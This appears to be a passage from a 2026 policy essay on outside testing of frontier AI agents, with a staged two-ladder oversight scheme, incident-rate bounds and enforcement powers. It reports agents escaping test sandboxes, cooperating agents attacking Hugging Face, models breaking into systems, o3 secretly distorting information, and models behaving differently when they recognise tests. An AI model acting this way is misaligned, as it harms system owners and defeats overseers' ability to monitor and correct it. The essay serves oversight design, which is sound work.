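By early December, Apollo was complaining publicly. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to tell whether models could act against their users. Apollo's head of research said Apollo could examine only one part of one model's training. An OpenAI employee replied that this part was a frontier model's complete training run, according to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026).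 Both descriptions could be accurate. A full training run provides a lot of evidence, but not about how OpenAI's employees use its other models.

Apollo could complain because it had negotiated the right to describe the limits it worked under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential. They are probably the most useful part of the agreement because, although OpenAI can still withhold evidence, the public can find out that it did.

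Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, and this arrangement seems to be what they had in mind. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs, and Transluce plans to document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes the Forum's minimum conditions as covering access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside.

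Legal duties don't yet fill the gap. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to use qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a company searches for a suitable one and can't find any. Illinois chose an audit law, SB 315. An audit can establish whether a developer followed its own procedures, but it works as a gate only if the developer has to wait for the result. The White House accord has had at least some effect, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its four pilots support its commitments under the accord.

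### An illustrative scheme with two ladders

The scheme below illustrates how an authority created by law might supervise outside testing of the most capable models. Nobody has adopted this scheme, and its numbers are only examples.

One ladder controls tester access:

| Step | What testers get | Gate | What halts it | Who decides | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release candidate | The planned public version, for 20 working days | Identity and conflict-of-interest checks | Use outside the agreed tasks | Developer | Authority |
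| Safeguards off | The same version without classifiers, on inspected machines | An outside check of the tester's security | Credentials or sensitive outputs leave the machines | Authority | Developer |
| Internal records | Transcripts, training versions, monitoring alerts, incident logs | No unresolved leak | A leak suspends the person responsible | Authority | Developer's board |
| Embedded | Internal messages and a free choice of interviewees, for six months | A completed review of records | A leak, with a ruling within five days | Authority | Developer's board and the public |

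The other controls environment reach:

| Step | What the agent can affect | Most runs | Gate | What halts it | Who decides | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed simulation | Nothing outside the test machine | 300, then 3,000 | An outsider tries to open a connection and fails | Any outside traffic | Tester | Authority |
| Private network | Real software on the tester's own machines | 1,000 | 300 clean runs; the monitor catches 59 of 59 planted violations | An escape, or too many minor violations | Authority | Developer |
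| Listed live sites | Nothing; it can only read pages | 100 | 1,000 supervised escape attempts fail | Any attempt to change a site or visit another | Authority | Site owners |
| Supervised internet | Outside systems, after a person approves each action | 5 | A question that no narrower step can answer | Any unapproved action | Authority | Affected owners and the public |

In both ladders, testers and developers can halt a test, but only the authority can restart it. In an emergency, they must also warn the owner of any affected system and everyone else who uses the same test environment within 24 hours. Such a warning would have helped the three developers that used Irregular's test environments.

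Catching all 59 planted violations shows that the monitor works, because a monitor that caught only 95% of violations would have less than a 5% chance of doing so. For minor violations, the tester can use the running score, which halts a trial when it reaches 20, but any escape stops everything.

Testers get more access automatically if the authority doesn't answer a request for it within ten working days, but the agent's reach stays the same if a request to widen it goes unanswered. The rules differ because a mistake about access may expose a developer's trade secret, while a mistake about reach may harm people who have never heard of the test.

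The scheme also never allows a model without its safeguards a live connection. AISI's July tests broke this rule, so under the scheme they would have needed copies of the download sites the agents used. The scheme might not have stopped the OpenAI agents as easily, because one of them escaped long after early attempts had failed. The supervised escape attempts would therefore have to last as long as the real runs.

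### How large can the next stage be?

Suppose an agent completes 300 runs without an incident. Its incident rate is then below about 1%, with 95% confidence, by the 3/*n* bound. If the tester then allows 3,000 runs, a rate just under that bound would still result in about 30 incidents.

The true rate may be much lower. An assessor who started by treating all rates as equally likely would expect about 10 incidents, and one with good engineering evidence would expect fewer. But a tester who has only the 300 runs can't rule out 30 incidents.

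More generally, if the next stage has *k* times as many runs as the clean record so far, the bound allows about 3*k* incidents during that stage. A stage as long as the record allows three. To keep the bound at one incident, the next stage can be only a third as long as the record, or 100 runs after 300. The total then grows by a third at each stage, so going from 300 runs to about 3,000 would take eight stages and reaching a million would take 29, even if every run stayed clean.

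That pace is unnecessarily slow if an incident only means rebuilding a test machine, and much too fast if an incident could shut down a hospital. So the size of a step has to depend on how bad an incident could be as well as how often incidents happen. Suppose the authority allows an expected loss of at most $50,000 per stage, calculated with the rate at its upper bound:

| Worst loss from one incident | Next stage after 300 clean runs | Clean runs needed before a stage of 3,000 |
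|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5,000 runs | 180 |
| $50,000 | 100 runs | 9,000 |
| $1 million | 5 runs | 180,000 |

The illustrative limits of 100 and 5 runs for live systems come from this calculation. They shrink as the agent's reach grows, whereas San Francisco's proposal lets a taxi fleet grow at each stage. Increasing the numbers is safer with taxis than with agents, because one crash can do only limited damage.

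The calculation optimistically assumes that an agent causes incidents no more often with a live connection than without one, which can't be confirmed from the 300 clean runs. Capping the number of runs limits the loss even if this assumption is wrong, because five runs that each cost at most $1 million can't cost more than $5 million in total. But someone still has to estimate the worst loss per run, which is easy to get wrong for an agent that can copy itself or message a million people.

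### If one incident is too many

No number of clean runs could justify a test that might cause irreversible harm, such as releasing a dangerous pathogen or destroying a country's banking records. If the possible loss has no limit, the formula allows no runs. A scheme built on learning from incidents seems useless when recovery from the first one could be impossible.

Stages can limit what an agent can destroy. For the worst dangers, testers should find out in simulation whether a model *can* cause the harm and never give it the chance on a live system. A few runs can be enough, as they were when AISI tested Astra on its simulated company network. If the model causes the harm in simulation, it does not get wider access, however well it behaved elsewhere.

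But this works only if the isolation holds, and a model capable of catastrophe may also be good at escaping. Running the model on the developer's own research network is risky too, and that probably happens before any outside tester sees it. The staged limits on reach would therefore have to cover the developer's own use.

Some critics think even that isn't enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Congressman Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. Amodei replies that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states would build such systems first. A staged scheme can't settle this argument, but it is compatible with a ban above some level of capability, because the authority could refuse to open even the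 closed simulation.

### If small stages mislead

A small stage may fail to predict a larger one because agents affect each other. If a tester runs 300 agents one at a time and nothing goes wrong, that is weak evidence about what 300 agents would do running at once. Ten agents form 45 pairs that could cooperate, while the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July test formed 719,400, and many of them did cooperate.

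Researchers don't yet know how to test for this well. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that going from a single model to many interacting agents adds so many sources of variation that "It's a mess." Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, after investigating the July attack, acknowledged there weren't good ways to oversee what agents working together do and aim for. His team had so much material that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident.

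A tester can limit how many agents run at once, separately from the total number of runs, and raise that limit slowly. The tester also has to count agents that interact as one trial. If 300 agents share a message board, that is a single trial, and one trial without an incident shows with 95% confidence only that the incident rate is below 95%. Testing large groups therefore takes many agent runs, so it would be better to stop agents from communicating unless the test requires it.

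Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo, a new training method cut the rate at which the o3 model secretly withheld or distorted information from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warned that growing awareness of being tested might have affected the results. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the bad behaviour increased when the researchers removed the idea of being tested from the model's written reasoning, and decreased when they added it. The improvement may therefore be partly due to the model recognising the test.

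OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* later reported the opposite in another setting. Models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI was somewhat surprised, and suggests that a model's behavior depends on what it thinks the test is for. A model that thinks a blocked route is a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would obey in real use.

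A tester can't apply a fixed correction to test results, because even the direction of the error varies. But models that did better in OpenAI's test also tended to do better in real use. This supports using a stage to compare two models on the same tasks, though using it to predict how many incidents the next stage will bring is risky. The first runs of each wider stage should count as a new test, with a person checking each run before the next begins. This catches unexpected behaviour early, unless the agent saves its worst behaviour for later. Stages offer no good defence against a model that does this, which is why Apollo also wants to look at training records and the model's reasoning.

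### If limits hide the danger

Limits on access may cause testers to miss a danger. If an agent has no network connection, testers can't see how it would treat a real stranger's server, and if they have access to only one training run, they can't find a problem in another. Staged access could even do harm if the public took a clean result from a narrow test as proof that the model was safe.

In 2026, testers mostly lacked information rather than a wider environment for the agents. METR could study the Hugging Face attack through transcripts without letting an agent carry out another attack. AISI needed the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and Apollo wants access to more of OpenAI's training and staff. If access to information is staged separately from the agents' environment, testers can get all of this while the agents stay in a closed simulation.

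A few questions do need wider reach because, as Irregular points out, real attackers use the internet, and a copy of ten websites is a poor imitation of it. For these, the authority could allow the five supervised runs, though they would almost certainly miss a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs. Or it could accept that it doesn't know the answer and keep the gate shut.

Developers also have legitimate reasons to limit access. One person told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. The companies have discussed banning evaluators from working at two rivals at once and having an employee observe embedded teams. The ban seems reasonable, but the observer is harder to accept because an employee who wants to report a problem may not do so in front of a colleague.

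The scheme could discourage unnecessary secrecy. If a developer refuses a tester's request, the tester publishes the refusal and the authority treats the question as unanswered. A developer could still keep its incident logs private, but it couldn't then use its good record to pass the next gate. Apollo and Transluce have already negotiated the right to report refusals, but OpenAI doesn't need their approval before it goes ahead.

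### Who could enforce it?

At present the developer mostly enforces its own scheme. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access, it can appeal to the company's executives, and then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also get Transluce's unredacted report. This appeal route is better than going back to the person who refused the request, but it stays within OpenAI's own organisation.

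California's DMV has powers that no American body has over AI testing:

| Power | California DMV, for driverless cars | American authorities, for frontier AI tests |
|---|---|---|
| Require permission first | Three permits | No general licence; the June 2026 order rules out a mandatory one |
| Reduce the scope | Can cut vehicles, area, hours and speed | Can ask the developer |
| Stop it immediately | Yes, for an imminent hazard | No dedicated power; an export control stopped Fable 5 |
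| Check what happened | Regular reports, and notices from police | Some incident reports, and voluntary access for testers |
| Respond to false information | Can suspend the permit | Can sue afterwards |

California has used the last of these, suing OpenAI in November, ITPro reports. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The lawsuit may make OpenAI and its rivals more careful, but it comes after the harm, and a court could take years to reach the kind of decision the DMV can make in a day.

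Amodei (2026) now wants Congress to give the government stronger powers, and sets out principles for the legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises the main ones. Government agencies or licensed private testers would carry out mandatory tests. Evaluators would have the same kind of access as an employee. The authorities could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards. Developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself.

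This would cover much of what the illustrative scheme needs, but an AI authority would also need powers smaller than blocking a whole model, like those the DMV gained in 2026. It should be able to halve the number of agents running at once, or close one connection, without stopping every test. If its only penalty is as large as blocking the model, it may hesitate to act on an early warning.

The European Commission already has some of these powers under the EU's AI Act. It can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, so it's less clear how far these powers would help with an unreleased model being tested in California.

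An AI authority would also find it harder than the DMV to learn what happened. Driverless cars use public roads, where anyone can see one block a fire engine, but AI tests run on private machines, and even the victims of Anthropic's models hadn't noticed the break-ins. The authority would need its own copy of the network logs, sent automatically as each test runs, and enough skilled staff to read them. Such people are scarce, and most work for the developers or for the small groups that the developers already choose as evaluators.
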